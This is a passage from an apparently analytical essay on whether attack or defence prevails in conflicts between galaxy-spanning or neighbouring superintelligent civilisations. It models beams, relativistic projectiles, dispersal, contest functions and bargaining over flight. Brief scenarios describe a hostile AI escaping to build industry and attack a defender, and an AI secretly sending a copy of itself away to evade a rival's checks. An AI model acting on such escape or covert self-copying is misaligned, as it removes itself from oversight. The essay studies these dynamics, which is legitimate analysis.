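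Things that cannot move have few other protections. Millidge mentions shields, which might need more material than several stars contain, and sheltering in the shadow of a large black hole. According to the critique, a black hole bends passing light inwards, so much of the region behind it would get more light. Millidge already thought the sheltered region would be small.

### Relativistic projectiles

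The attacker can also send solid objects at a large fraction of the speed of light. They need no explosives, because their kinetic energy is enough to destroy what they hit. Fixed lasers or magnetic launchers in the attacker's galaxy would accelerate them, so they would not need to carry launch fuel.

Light from the launch reaches the defender before the projectile does. If the projectile travels L light years at a fraction β of the speed of light, the defender has L(1/β − 1) years of warning. A projectile from Andromeda at 0.9 of the speed of light would take 2.78 million years to arrive, and the light would take 2.5 million, which leaves about 280,000 years of warning. Millidge and Wiblin both give 250,000. The warning is much shorter if the defender misses the launch and sees the projectile only when it is closer.

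| | Half the speed of light | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning if seen at launch | 2.5 million years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |
| Warning if seen 100,000 light years away | 100,000 years | 11,000 years | 1,000 years |
| Warning if seen 1,000 light years away | 1,000 years | 110 years | 10 years |
| Warning if seen 1 light-hour away | 1 hour | 7 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Impact energy per kilogram (TNT) | 3 megatons | 28 megatons | 130 megatons |

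Unlike a beam, a projectile can correct its aim in flight. Millidge expects it to survey the target galaxy during the last ten thousand to hundred thousand years of its flight and then choose something to hit. A sideways speed of three kilometres per second would move it one light year off its original path in a hundred thousand years. It could keep steering until impact, which makes it better suited than a beam to hitting moving habitats.

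The defender first has to detect the projectiles. An attacker could hide the launches among the rest of its industry, keep the projectiles cold, and have them radiate their waste heat backwards. The defender could build enormous telescopes and place sensors hundreds of thousands of light years outside its galaxy. Millidge thinks the defender would probably detect the projectiles, because hardly any natural objects between galaxies are as large or as fast.

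Even a perfectly cold projectile would give off some signal. Space is full of faint microwave radiation left over from the early universe, and Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015) show in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* that a very fast object would scatter it in a recognisable way. If a flat-fronted projectile moving at 0.9 of the speed of light reflects this radiation straight ahead, the radiation's frequency rises nineteenfold. The signal from a small projectile would still be very weak, and a pointed nose could send most of it sideways.

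Dust might also reveal or destroy the projectile. Armstrong and Sandberg consider a probe with a one-square-centimetre front that can survive a grenade blast. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would destroy it. Given their estimate of how common such grains are, only about one probe in 1,500 would hit one between Andromeda and the Milky Way. Dust is much denser inside a galaxy, and Millidge suggests that the defender could spread more of it along the likely approaches to damage projectiles and reveal them by making them flash.

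Once the defender has found a projectile, it can use lasers to burn off part of the surface, which blinds the sensors and pushes the projectile sideways. The defender does not have to destroy the projectile, because space is so empty that a projectile that can no longer steer will almost certainly hit nothing. The lasers also get more accurate as the projectile approaches, because the light has less distance to travel.

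The critique replies that this push would take a lot of energy, and estimates that moving a million-tonne projectile 100 kilometres off course would require about 10²⁰ joules. But at 0.9 of the speed of light the projectile carries 1.2 × 10²⁶ joules, over a million times as much, and the attacker has to supply all of it. The critique also assumes that a defender who sees the projectile one light-hour away has 4,000 seconds to act. The light takes 3,600 of those seconds to arrive, and the laser beam needs about half of the remaining 400 to reach the projectile. The push would then take about twenty times as much energy, but the attacker would still use more than 50,000 times as much as the defender.

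An attacker could send more projectiles at any one place than the defender could stop, a possibility raised by a reader of the forum version of Wiblin's piece. In about twelve seconds, a galaxy produces enough energy to launch a quintillion (10¹⁸) one-tonne projectiles at 0.9 of the speed of light. Millidge imagines that the lasers around one star could stop perhaps a thousand a second. Stopping a quintillion at that rate would take thirty million years, and help from other stars would probably arrive too late. Interception alone cannot protect any particular place from an attacker willing to concentrate on it, so the defender survives only if it can withstand losing that place.

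### Invasion ships

An attacker can destroy a galaxy's industry with beams and projectiles, but it has to land something to take possession of the galaxy's matter, and anything it lands must first slow down.

A rocket has to carry its braking fuel all the way, and the launcher has to accelerate that fuel too. The relativistic rocket equation is

Δv = c tanh[(u/c) ln(m₀/m₁)],

where Δv is the speed to lose, u measures how much push the rocket gets from its fuel, and m₀ and m₁ are the masses before and after braking. The starting mass grows exponentially as the engine gets weaker. Armstrong and Sandberg applied the equation to a replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself from local material, weighing 30 grams. With a fusion rocket it would need a starting mass of 20 kilograms to stop from half the speed of light, 13.6 tonnes from 0.8, and over a billion tonnes from 0.99. A rocket using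 antimatter, which releases far more energy, would need only 3.2 kilograms even at 0.99.

Wiblin says a ship needs about as much equipment for braking as for speeding up. For a fusion rocket at 0.8 of the speed of light, this is a large underestimate, because the ship would weigh 450,000 times its payload. An attacker could avoid most of this weight with a magnetic sail, which brakes by dragging on the thin gas and magnetic fields of the target galaxy.

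Either method can reveal the ship. A braking rocket points its exhaust towards the defender, perhaps for thousands of years, and a magnetic sail glows as it drags. Millidge calls the result a gigantic beacon, which is a fair description of a fleet, but the 30-gram replicator would be much harder to detect from light years away. If it spent a thousand years braking from 0.8 of the speed of light, its fusion rocket would release about 140 megawatts on average, as much as a small power station. A galaxy full of telescopes might still find it.

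An invasion ship is easy to steer because it can choose where to land as it approaches. Building an industry after landing is harder, because the machine is small and delicate and the defenders have had millions of years to prepare. Any new factory gives off heat and uses matter that the defenders may be watching. Millidge therefore expects invasion to work only late in a war, when replicators might grow in wrecked areas that the defenders can no longer watch.

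### Dispersal and its price

Millidge expects a competent attacker to spend millions of years mapping the other galaxy, then use beams against fixed targets and projectiles against moving ones, timed to arrive together. However, projectiles travelling at 0.9 of the speed of light must leave 280,000 years before the beams. If the defender sees them leave, the attack is no longer a surprise. Even if it doesn't, the attacker must wait five million years after firing its beams to see what they did, and until then must either keep firing blindly or stop.

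The defender protects itself mainly by having no centre. It draws the hydrogen out of its stars and shares it among billions of habitats, each with enough fuel for billions of years. The habitats change course at random, at least once every few thousand years. Anything that must stay near a star or a black hole, such as a power plant, becomes expendable, and the minds that depend on it live elsewhere.

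Overlapping networks of sensors and lasers guard against projectiles, with enough spare capacity to keep working after heavy losses. Patrols look for replicators that have slipped through. So that it can rebuild, the defender also keeps factories and copies of its minds on obscure orbits, switched off and cold. It keeps weapons for retaliation as well.

The critique correctly objects that dispersed habitats give off as much waste heat in total as concentrated ones, so dispersal cannot hide a civilisation. Millidge does not expect it to. He describes a galaxy that glows evenly, with no bright point worth attacking.

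This protection has continuing drawbacks, even if nobody ever attacks. The habitats use fuel to change course, and Millidge expects them to get less from a star's hydrogen than a Dyson sphere would get from its light. A mind spread across habitats also has to wait for signals between its parts. A signal crosses a computer the size of the Earth in about 0.04 seconds, while a question and its answer take two years between habitats a light year apart. A dispersed civilisation can still contain many fast minds, but not the largest and fastest that its matter would allow, because those need a great deal of matter close together.

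A civilisation must scatter before it is attacked, because lasers arrive without warning. If it waited for an attack, it would lose its centre before it could scatter.

In the discussion of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, one commenter thought defence about 80 per cent likely to have the advantage in space, meaning that whoever reaches resources first can protect them with little effort. The same commenter saw a major counterargument, that the most efficient large structures may be easy targets because they cannot dodge fast enough. The defender would then have to give up its best structures, even if each laser shot used almost no resources. If dispersed habitats produced only 70 per cent as much as Dyson spheres, for example, the galaxy would lose 30 per cent of its potential output for as long as the threat lasted.

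### The same weapons at shorter range

Sandberg's view that the balance depends on scale fits these figures. The attacker's information is older at greater distances, so the area where a moving target might be grows with the square of the distance. At 4.2 light years, the distance to the nearest star, the information is only 8.4 years old when the beam arrives. A habitat that changes its speed by one kilometre per second is by then at most 265 million kilometres from where the attacker expects it. The output of one Sun-like star would light that area slightly more brightly than the Sun lights the Earth, and the output of a hundred would overheat anything inside it. From Andromeda, even 10³⁵ watts spread over the much larger area would not harm the same habitat.

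The attacker's equipment is also easier to build at this range. An emitter about 265 kilometres wide can produce a 300-kilometre spot at 4.2 light years, so Millidge's "thousands of kilometers" would be more than enough for a war between neighbouring stars. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Sandberg said he had calculated that a Dyson sphere used as a weapon could boil away planets many light years away, but he still thought people in freely moving spacecraft would be very hard to hit. Millidge also expects defence to keep an advantage between neighbouring stars, though only a small one.

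Close to a planet, the attacker may have the advantage instead. In *Offensive Dominance in Space*, a paper on US Space Force strategy, Goodman argues that better weapons, more mobile spacecraft and better tracking all favour attackers in space. This is compatible with Millidge's result, because Goodman is writing about present-day military competition, where nobody can hide light years away.

### Chain reactions

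These calculations all assume that an attacker must supply the energy for the damage it does. Carlsmith's commenters raised the possibility of weapons that avoid this requirement by setting off a self-sustaining reaction. An attacker might make stars explode, or collapse large bodies into black holes. The most extreme example is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and if someone pushed a small region into a lower one, the change could spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The commenter who favoured defence put the chance that some agent in our universe could cause this at perhaps 40 per cent, based on the opinions of the best-informed people they had heard from.

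Random motion, lasers and cold reserves would be useless against vacuum decay. Sandberg called even this a local problem, because the expansion of space would carry distant regions out of its reach. But gravity holds the Milky Way and Andromeda together, so vacuum decay started in either would eventually destroy both.

For the same reason, an attacker that wants resources gains nothing from vacuum decay, so the commenter treated it as separate from whether owners can defend what they have. Another participant suggested an exception: an agent that wanted to use its resources quickly might start the decay in its own region, so that rivals who preferred to wait would have less reason to fight over what remained. Exploding stars would be a more ordinary threat, because a distant attacker could survive the explosions and collect the debris. But a defender that had already emptied its stars would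 have little left to explode.

### What conquest costs and what it yields

Millidge concludes that conquering a prepared and equally capable galaxy takes more resources than it yields, so whoever settles a galaxy first keeps it. Even an agent that wanted only paperclips would make more of them by using its own galaxy than by invading another. An attack could still do harm. Even a careful defender might suffer large losses over millions of years, and an attacker that valued the damage for its own sake could keep up a siege indefinitely.

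This conclusion still holds under the corrected physics. Beams are harder to focus than Millidge thought, which mostly hurts the attacker, and defenders get slightly more warning of projectiles. Deflecting a projectile still takes a tiny fraction of the energy needed to launch it.

However, his claim about the resources a war would use needs more support than he gives it, because a galaxy is enormously valuable. Suppose the attacker devotes a tenth of its output to the war for ten million years, which equals one million years of its full output. If the conquered galaxy would then produce as much as the attacker's own for ten billion years, the attacker would gain ten thousand times what it used. On average, it would recover what it used even if its chance of success were only one in ten thousand.

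The attack could still be a bad investment for two reasons. First, the chance of conquest may be smaller than that, as Millidge's account of the defence suggests, though nobody can calculate it. Second, the attacker may lose much more than its ammunition. If fear of retaliation forced it to disperse as well, and dispersal reduced its output by a tenth for the next ten billion years, it would lose a further billion years of output. It would then need at least a one-in-ten chance of success to justify the war. If it had already dispersed for fear of someone else, starting the war would not add this loss.

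The rule that the first settler keeps its galaxy applies only once that settler has established defences. Millidge expects short wars when two groups of colonists reach a galaxy at about the same time. Wiblin concludes that a land grab lasting a few million years would almost entirely determine who owns what for the rest of time.

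## What changes when one side is more advanced

In Millidge's war between equals, the defender is protected because the attacker's information is outdated, projectiles take few resources to intercept, and the defender can disperse and keep hidden reserves. A more advanced attacker overcomes only some of these protections, and which ones depends on what it does better.

### Removing equality one piece at a time

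**Sensing.** Better telescopes would help an attacker find the cold factories that the defender keeps for rebuilding. They would not show where a moving habitat will be, because no telescope can see a change of course that the habitat has not yet made. The movements must be random, though, because a much more capable attacker might work out a simple formula from a long record of past movements.

Poor sensors are a more serious problem for the defender. Deflecting a projectile may take very little energy, but the defender has to find it first, and if the defender misses the launch, it may lose nearly all of its warning time.

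**Weapons.** Suppose each of the two AIs forty light years apart fires projectiles as fast as its ships. The neighbour's would travel at nine-tenths of the speed of light and the first AI's at one-tenth. The neighbour would have 360 years between seeing a launch and being hit, and the first AI 4.4. Each kilogram of the neighbour's projectiles would also strike with about 250 times as much energy. If their sensors and engines kept working under the defender's laser fire, the neighbour's projectiles could correct their course after every push. Interception would then take substantial resources, because the defender would have to destroy the projectiles or exhaust their fuel.

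A large enough advantage in energy defeats dispersal when the defender has only one solar system, but not when the defender is spread across a galaxy. If the attacker is forty light years away, its information about the defender's position will be eighty years old when its beam arrives. In that time, a habitat that changes its speed by one kilometre per second can end up 2.5 billion kilometres from its predicted position, which is most of the distance from the Sun to Uranus. With the output of 300 Sun-like stars, the attacker could light a disc of that radius about four times as brightly as the Sun lights the Earth. Machines built to work near Mercury could survive that. With ten thousand stars, the light would be about 140 times as bright as sunlight on Earth and could melt unprotected aluminium. The beam would cover nearly everything the defender owned at once, so moving around inside the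 disc would not help.

**Preparation.** Millidge's exception for young Kardashev III civilisations applies even if both sides have the same technology and energy. A young civilisation may not have dispersed, so most of its industry could still be around stars and near the black hole at its galaxy's centre, where beams can easily hit it.

This weakness matters less between galaxies than between nearby stars. If a beam from Andromeda hit the Milky Way today, the attacker would have aimed it using light that left the Milky Way five million years ago. The attacker could not have known about any civilisation that has spread through the Milky Way since then, and could have hit one only by firing at stars without knowing which were inhabited. An attacker forty light years away needs its target to stay unprepared for only eighty years.

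A civilisation on a single planet is vulnerable even to an attacker with no technological advantage, provided the attacker can build these weapons. The planet follows a predictable orbit, and its inhabitants have nowhere else to rebuild. Pulling the Earth apart takes about as much energy as the Sun produces in a week, and killing everything on its surface would take far less. Millidge points out that life on Earth has been visible from a distance for hundreds of millions of years, so its survival is some evidence against hostile neighbours. It is weaker evidence against neighbours that ignore plants and animals and attack only industry. Humans have had heavy industry for about two hundred years, so a beam sent in response could have reached the Earth by now only if it came from within about a hundred light years.

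### How large an advantage the attacker needs

A contest success function turns what each side invests in a conflict into a chance of winning. In a simple version that *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) calls the lottery form, a side that invests x against a rival's y wins with probability x/(x + y). *Dividing the Spoils* (2026), a study of contests between teams, includes a version with a built-in bias towards one side. That bias can represent both the attacker's technology and the natural advantage of defence:

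p = TAʳ / (TAʳ + kDʳ).

Here p is the attacker's chance of winning, and A and D are the resources that the attacker and defender commit. T, the technology multiplier, is how much more the attacker achieves with the same resources. k measures how many more resources an attack requires than the defence against it when both sides are equally advanced. The exponent r measures how strongly an advantage in resources raises a side's chance of winning. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) describes earlier research in which r is high for conventional warfare and low for guerrilla warfare.

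If defence takes one hundredth of the resources that attack does, so that k is 100, and r is 1, the attacker has a better than even chance only when TA is greater than 100D. This means its advantage in technology multiplied by its advantage in resources must be more than 100. With no advantage in either, its chance is 1 per cent. Ten times the defender's technology with equal resources raises this to 9 per cent, and ten times as much of both gives it an even chance. With a combined advantage of 1,000, its chance is 91 per cent. Millidge does not give an overall figure for k, so 100 is only an example.

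With these numbers, a very unequal pair can still be at a stalemate. In the earlier example, the old civilisation has a thousand stars and the technically superior newcomer has one. If both commit everything, the old civilisation has a better than even chance of conquering the newcomer only if the newcomer's technology is less than ten times as effective as its own. The newcomer would need technology 100,000 times as effective to have the same chance of conquering the old civilisation. Between those two figures, whichever side attacks will probably lose.

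The political scientist Stephen Van Evera suggests measuring the offence-defence balance by the resource advantage an aggressor needs for a given chance of conquest. In this example, an even chance requires an advantage of k/T. If T is greater than 100, an attacker can have fewer resources than its target and still probably win. This would be an exception to Van Evera's view that conquest is almost never easier than defence.

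An important weakness of the formula is that doubling both sides' resources never changes the result. In simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, Garfinkel and Dafoe found that growing investment on both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later. If each side has the resources to find only one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker gets in. A defender that can find and repair nearly all the flaws is much safer. But a weaker party may be unable to recognise some kinds of flaw however long it looks, so it might never reach the stage at which further investment favours defence.

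T also varies between forms of conflict. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* asks how many extra drones a less intelligent AI would need to defeat a more intelligent one in the air. The answer might be very different for hacking or persuasion. The essay argues that an attacker can choose whichever form suits it best, while the defender has to be ready for all of them. If intelligence is decisive in even one area, the more intelligent side can win there and use its gains elsewhere.

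One reader of the essay objected that Russia could also choose how to attack Ukraine and still failed to conquer it quickly. German submarines did great damage to Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany lost the war. An advantage in one area is decisive only if it lets one side attack something the other cannot do without. Such a target is easier to find on a planet than in a dispersed civilisation.

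### Numbers and quality

In *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), the English engineer Frederick Lanchester described a kind of battle in which numbers matter more than quality. Suppose every ship can fire at any enemy ship, and each of A's ships destroys *a* ships per day while each of B's destroys *b*. If A has *x* ships and B has *y*, A loses *b* × *y* ships per day and B loses *a* × *x*. It follows that *ax*² − *by*² stays constant throughout the battle, so A wins if *ax*² is greater than *by*², a result known as Lanchester's square law. If the ships are equally good, a fleet of 1,000 can destroy a fleet of 600 and have 800 left.

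Better weapons only make each ship destroy enemies faster. Extra ships also increase the fleet's rate of destruction, and they spread the enemy's fire over more targets, so a fleet's strength is proportional to the quality of its ships times the square of their number. A wins under the same condition that gives it a better than even chance in the contest function when r is 2. The table shows what multiple of the defender's resources an attacker must exceed if k is 100.

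| Attacker's technology (T) | Resources needed if r = 1 | Resources needed under the square law |
|---|---|---|
| Same as defender's | 100 times | 10 times |
| 10 times as effective | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times as effective | the same | the same |
| 10,000 times as effective | one hundredth | one tenth |

The square law therefore makes conquest easier for a rich attacker and harder for a poor but advanced one. It applies only where ships can concentrate their fire. If they fight one against one or fire blindly into an area, a fleet's strength is proportional to its numbers rather than to their square. The square law fits a battle around one planet better than bombardment between galaxies, which is closer to blind fire.

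An advanced but outnumbered attacker should try to fight its enemy one small group at a time. If the newcomer sends ten ships against a thousand in one place, each of its ships has to be 10,000 times as effective as an enemy ship. If the thousand are split into ten equal groups that it can fight in turn, each of its ships has to be only 1,000 times as effective. The old civilisation might need centuries to gather its ships from a thousand stars, so it may lose much of the benefit of its numbers.

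### Time to attack and time to defend

In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use time instead of resources to predict who wins. They want to know whether the future will contain one dominant superintelligence or several, which they call the polarity problem. In their model, the leading AI's attack succeeds if

AT < LT + DT,

where AT is the time it needs to plan and carry out an attack, DT is the time its rival needs to prepare a defence, and LT is the rival's lag, meaning how much later it started.

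An AI that starts slightly later than its rival can lose before its defence is ready. Suppose two AIs on the same computer network start one day apart, an attack takes ten days and a defence takes twenty. The earlier AI attacks on day 10, but the later AI's defence would not be ready until day 21. The later AI would have lost even if they had started together, because defending takes longer than attacking.

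A long lag can also be harmless. Suppose the leader is forty light years away and needs fifty years to attack, 44 of them in flight at nine-tenths of the speed of light. If its rival starts thirty years later and needs five years to scatter its industry, the rival is ready in year 35, fifteen years before the attack arrives. An attack between Andromeda and the Milky Way must take at least 2.5 million years, so even a lag of two million years would be harmless if the defender could prepare in less than half a million.

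The leader always wins in this model if either the lag or the time to defend is longer than the time to attack. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, someone expects the lag to be months and attack and defence to take days, and so puts the leader's chance of victory at 92 per cent or more. In another, the lag averages 15 units of time, an attack takes about 30 and a defence about 3, so the leader's chance is only about 0.3 per cent.

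The model assumes that both sides need the same time for the same task and that a completed defence works permanently. A large technology gap makes both assumptions doubtful. The weaker party may take longer to complete the same task, and a defence against every weapon it knows about may not stop one it has not thought of.

The model also ignores how powerful each side is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest fixing this by letting capability grow with time and using the result in a contest function. If both sides have the same technology and double their resources every year, a side that is five years ahead has 32 times the resources of the other. With k at 100 and r at 1, its chance of winning is 24 per cent. For an even chance, it needs a lead of about 6.6 doublings, which takes 6.6 years if resources double yearly but less than seven months if they double monthly.

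### Whether technology gaps last

If both sides keep inventing until nothing important is left to invent, the gap between them eventually closes. An attacker also loses part of its lead while its weapons travel. Suppose both sides improve at the same rate, and the attacker is 40 light years away and 300 years ahead. Its projectiles take 44 years to arrive, so they are 256 years ahead of the defences they meet. If the attacker was only 40 years ahead at launch, its projectiles would arrive four years behind the defences. It could send them better software on the way, but the software would be 40 years old when they received it.

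An attacker in Andromeda would have to be more than 2.5 million years ahead for its weapons to arrive with any advantage, because they would take at least that long to reach the Milky Way. Both sides would probably have reached technological maturity long before then, so a technology gap is mainly a danger between neighbours.

The opposing argument is that an early lead may grow before maturity can close the gap. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers an economy in which AI does all the work and output can pay for more AI. Growth may then speed up as the economy gets larger. If the growth rate is proportional to size, a leader that starts with 1 unit of output against a rival's 0.9 will have about twice the rival's output by the time the leader has grown tenfold, and twelve times as much by the time it has grown a hundredfold. If both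 instead grew exponentially at the same rate, the leader would stay 11 per cent larger.

Forethought thinks the most convincing objection to one country outgrowing the rest is that the others can copy its inventions, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Preventing this would take a large, coordinated effort, which a country of competing companies might not make. A single superintelligence would have less trouble coordinating. A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* adds that spying gets harder once AIs do all the research, because no human knows the secrets. A weaker party can still learn from captured machines, and seeing a ship travel at nine-tenths of the speed of light at least proves that such speeds are possible.

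A race to build a Dyson swarm around the Sun shows how a small lead could become a large one. According to one online essay, construction would take decades, with collectors powering the machines that build more collectors. Nearly all the growth would come at the end, when the first builder would have about five times its rival's energy. The later a rival started, the more collectors it would need to launch to catch up. If it started four years late, it would need about eighty times as many as the leader began with. If the leader kept its fivefold advantage until all the free material was used up, it would permanently own five-sixths of the swarm.

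The essay divides the contest for humanity's future into three stages, over the Earth, the Solar System and the galaxy. It gives about a 70 per cent chance that the first stage is decisive, about 30 per cent that the second is, and very little that the third is. Davidson replied that Earth has so much room for growth that an actor might gain a decisive advantage without going to space.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that construction could be much faster. A colony of a million tonnes that doubled every month would match the mass of Mercury in about four years. At that rate, a one-year lead would make the leader about 4,000 times as large as its rival. But Kokotajlo did not expect a one-year gap, because everyone with the necessary technology would know the danger and start growing immediately. That is a good reason to doubt large gaps between rivals on one planet, but not between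 civilisations around different stars, which may have started millions of years apart without knowing about each other.

These calculations depend heavily on how quickly machines can copy themselves. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) notes that hardly anyone has estimated how long AIs would need to develop particular technologies such as Dyson spheres. It found one public example, Damon Binder's estimate that a solar power industry built by robots could double in weeks.

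Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a great power of the early twentieth century could have conquered the world if it had been thirty years ahead of the others. By this rough comparison, if AI makes progress ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of four months to three years might be enough. Kokotajlo later called one of the 2019 post's key arguments importantly flawed and offered an improved version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

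The two arguments are compatible, because a leader can use a temporary technology gap to gain a permanent advantage in resources. In Forethought's example, a country with 90 per cent of the world's output would eventually run out of things to invent, and the others would catch up technologically. If it had claimed 90 per cent of the Solar System by then, it would still stay ahead. A weaker party that expects technological maturity to make it safe therefore also needs to hold on to enough matter and energy until then.

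### Why short distances favour the attacker

Inside a solar system, an attack arrives before the defender can invent anything new, and one side can quickly bring all its forces together. *Colder Wars*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, argues that attackers have an even greater advantage there than they had in the early Cold War. Branwen thinks that asteroids and comets aimed at a planet, like nuclear missiles, could come from many directions at once with little warning and cause enormous damage, and that no defence could reliably stop them. An attacker could choose an object in the Kuiper Belt, a region beyond Neptune with an estimated 70,000 objects more than 100 kilometres across, and cover it in soot to make it harder to see.

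These attacks would be slow without powerful engines. An object nudged from forty times the Earth's distance from the Sun would take about 46 years to fall to the Earth's orbit. Ten years before impact, changing its speed by two centimetres per second would make it miss. A defender as advanced as the attacker would have a good chance of finding it in that time. Such an attack is much more likely to succeed against a defender that cannot track distant objects or reach them.

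*Colder Wars* also considers the defender's advantages. A planet can hold larger telescopes and lasers than a ship can, protect them under hundreds of metres of rock and use its oceans to absorb waste heat. But an attacker could also bury lasers in the asteroid it aims at the planet. These would only need to stop the defenders from deflecting the asteroid before it hit. Branwen is unsure which side would have the advantage, but goes on to assume that attackers would.

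If attackers have the advantage nearby, a defender cannot safely leave the rest of its solar system unused. Suppose a friendly AI protects the Earth, but the people who control it do not want to settle space. A hostile AI escapes, builds industry among the asteroids and returns with a laser wider than the Earth. The defending AI could lose even if it was better designed, because its rival had far more resources. According to this minimum-defence argument, a defender must use enough of the system's resources to defeat any weapon a rival could build from the rest.

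Under the contest function, if both sides have the same technology and r is 1, the defender needs at least 1/(1 + k) of all available resources to keep the attacker's chance of winning at or below one half. That share is about 1 per cent if attack takes a hundred times as many resources as defence, half if they take the same amount, and three-quarters if attack takes only a third as much. The defender would need a larger share in each case if the attacker had better technology.

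The defender could also look for escaped rivals and destroy them while they are small. A million-tonne colony that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times larger after a year, but would still have less than a ten-billionth of Mercury's mass. A small projectile might wreck even a large space laser, since the laser would be thin and very wide. Policing the Solar System would use far fewer resources than filling it with industry, but it would work only if the defender could recognise hostile colonies.

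If an undiscovered weapon could defeat the defender, the defender also has to invent that weapon, or a defence against it, before a rival does. The old civilisation that stopped looking for better methods is safe while it has no neighbours. Once a nearby newcomer starts to overtake its technology, its thousand stars protect it only until the newcomer's weapons are good enough to outweigh them.

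## When leaving beats fighting or giving in

A civilisation that expects a rival's weapons to overtake its defences can leave before they do. Flight gives the weaker party a second fallback besides war. It should flee if eR − c is greater than both s and w, where

- e is its chance of escaping
- R is the value of what it could reach and keep
- c is the cost of the ships and fuel
- s is the stronger party's best offer
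- w is what the weaker party expects from a war.

Suppose, as before, that A would win a war against B with probability 0.98, and that each side would use up resources worth 1 per cent of the prize by fighting. B expects about 1 per cent of the prize from a war, and A offers it 2 per cent. B could instead flee to a distant star cluster that A has not reached. The cluster is worth a tenth as much as the prize. If B has a 60 per cent chance of escaping and the ships take resources worth 1 per cent of the prize, flight is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 per cent, so B should leave. It should accept A's offer only if its chance of escaping is below 30 per cent.

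### Exit as bargaining power

A would have to offer more than 5 per cent to persuade B to stay, and might prefer to let B go. If A has no use for the cluster and does not fear B's return, B's departure leaves both sides better off than the original offer would, because A gets the whole prize without a fight and B gets 5 per cent instead of 2.

A loses more from B's escape if A had planned to settle the cluster itself. In the table, the prize is worth 100 and the cluster 10. A settles the cluster if B stays or fails to escape, and the winner of a war takes everything.

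| What happens | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| B accepts 2 | 108 | 2 |
| B flees | 104 | 5 |
| A offers 5.5 and B stays | 104.5 | 5.5 |
| A attacks before B can leave | 106.8 | 1.2 |

A would give B up to 6 to stay, and B would stay for anything above 5. The width of this bargaining range equals the resources the ships would use, which a deal saves, just as the width of the range in Fearon's model equals the losses from war. Because B can leave, the least it will accept rises from 1.2 to 5.

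However, A may be able to attack before B's ships are ready. A would then expect 106.8 from attacking, but could keep at most 105 under any deal that B would accept. A threat to leave therefore helps B only once B can carry it out, and it is dangerous while B is still building its ships. A could also stop B from leaving, perhaps by stationing warships around B's system. B would then have to accept 2 again, so A would gain from the blockade if it used up less than 3.

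An agent that runs on computers can also copy itself, so it can both stay and leave. B could accept A's offer and secretly send a copy to the cluster. The smallest replicator that Armstrong and Sandberg considered weighs 30 grams, so A might never find out that one had left. A has little reason to offer B anything for staying if A cannot check that no copy has left.

### Villages that could not leave

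Human history provides some evidence about what happens to losers who cannot get away. For most of the human past, people lived in independent bands and villages. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro (1970), in *A Theory of the Origin of the State*, asked why some of these groups came under central governments that could tax their members and draft them for war. He thought war was necessary but not sufficient, because people had fought wars in many places where no state formed.

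Carneiro compared the Amazon basin with the coastal valleys of Peru. Even in the more crowded parts of the Amazon, villages were at least 10 to 15 miles apart. A defeated village could move to another part of the forest and farm about as well as before. The victors made no real effort to rule or tax the losers, which would have been difficult when the losers could leave. War spread the villages out and kept them independent.

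Mountains, desert, sea and neighbouring villages blocked every way out of the Peruvian valleys. When farmland ran short, villages fought over it. A defeated village that was not destroyed or driven out had to submit to the victor. It usually had to grow more food to pay tribute, and sometimes it lost its independence altogether. Repeated conquests combined villages into chiefdoms, and later chiefdoms into kingdoms.

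The theory has had a mixed reception. Carneiro said he had inferred the Peruvian history, though he thought it fitted the archaeological evidence. Zinkina, Korotayev and Andreev (2016), in *Circumscription Theory of the Origins of the State*, object that he implicitly assumed every community wanted to conquer its neighbours. Chacon and colleagues, in *From Chiefdom to State*, conclude that closed surroundings are neither necessary nor sufficient for a state, although they accept that states arose in many such places during extreme conflict. Stocker and Xi'ao (2019), in *Early State Formation*, reject the theory completely and attribute early states to unusually abundant food.

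Williams and Mesoudi, in *A formal test using agent-based models of the circumscription theory*, simulated settlements with different barriers to movement. Crowding by other settlements promoted hierarchy the most, while natural barriers sometimes hindered it.

These objections mostly concern where states come from. The bargaining argument needs only the claim that losers get worse terms when they cannot leave, and Carneiro's comparison supports that, though not conclusively. If crowding matters more than geography, a weaker superintelligence has better prospects while most of the galaxy is empty. Once other civilisations have claimed the stars around it, it may have nowhere to go, even with very fast ships. It is also worse off than an Amazonian village in one respect, because fleeing would probably mean abandoning most of its industry.

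### Why animals often retreat

Animals also compete with stronger rivals, and many give way without a serious fight. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) looked for evolutionarily stable strategies. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once a whole population follows it, no rare alternative can do better and spread.

In one of their models, the prize is worth V, a serious injury costs D, and the stronger animal wins a fight with probability x. The weaker animal can expect (1 − x)V − xD from fighting and nothing from retreating. Retreat is therefore better if

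D/V > (1 − x)/x.

If two animals are equally strong, retreat is worthwhile only when the harm from an injury would exceed the value of the prize. If the stronger wins 98 per cent of fights, retreat is worthwhile for the weaker when that harm would exceed only about 2 per cent of the prize's value.

Maynard Smith and Parker also modelled a contest in rounds, like two rams butting heads, in which the animals learn who is stronger as they go. The prize was worth 10, and the penalties for losing the first four rounds were 1, 2, 4 and 8. When the stronger animal won 95 per cent of rounds, the stable strategy was to give up after losing once. When the animals were equal, only 28 per cent gave up that early and the rest kept going for four rounds.

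Fights still happen for several reasons. An animal with little chance of finding a territory elsewhere has more reason to risk injury, so it should fight harder. Rivals may also misjudge which of them is stronger, or have no difference that could settle the contest. In an experiment with swallowtail butterflies, a researcher let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks. An intruder normally retreats from the male already there, but when the researcher released these two together, they had a long and damaging fight. Two superintelligences might make the same mistake, each treating an empty star as its own, if both had sent probes there before detecting each other.

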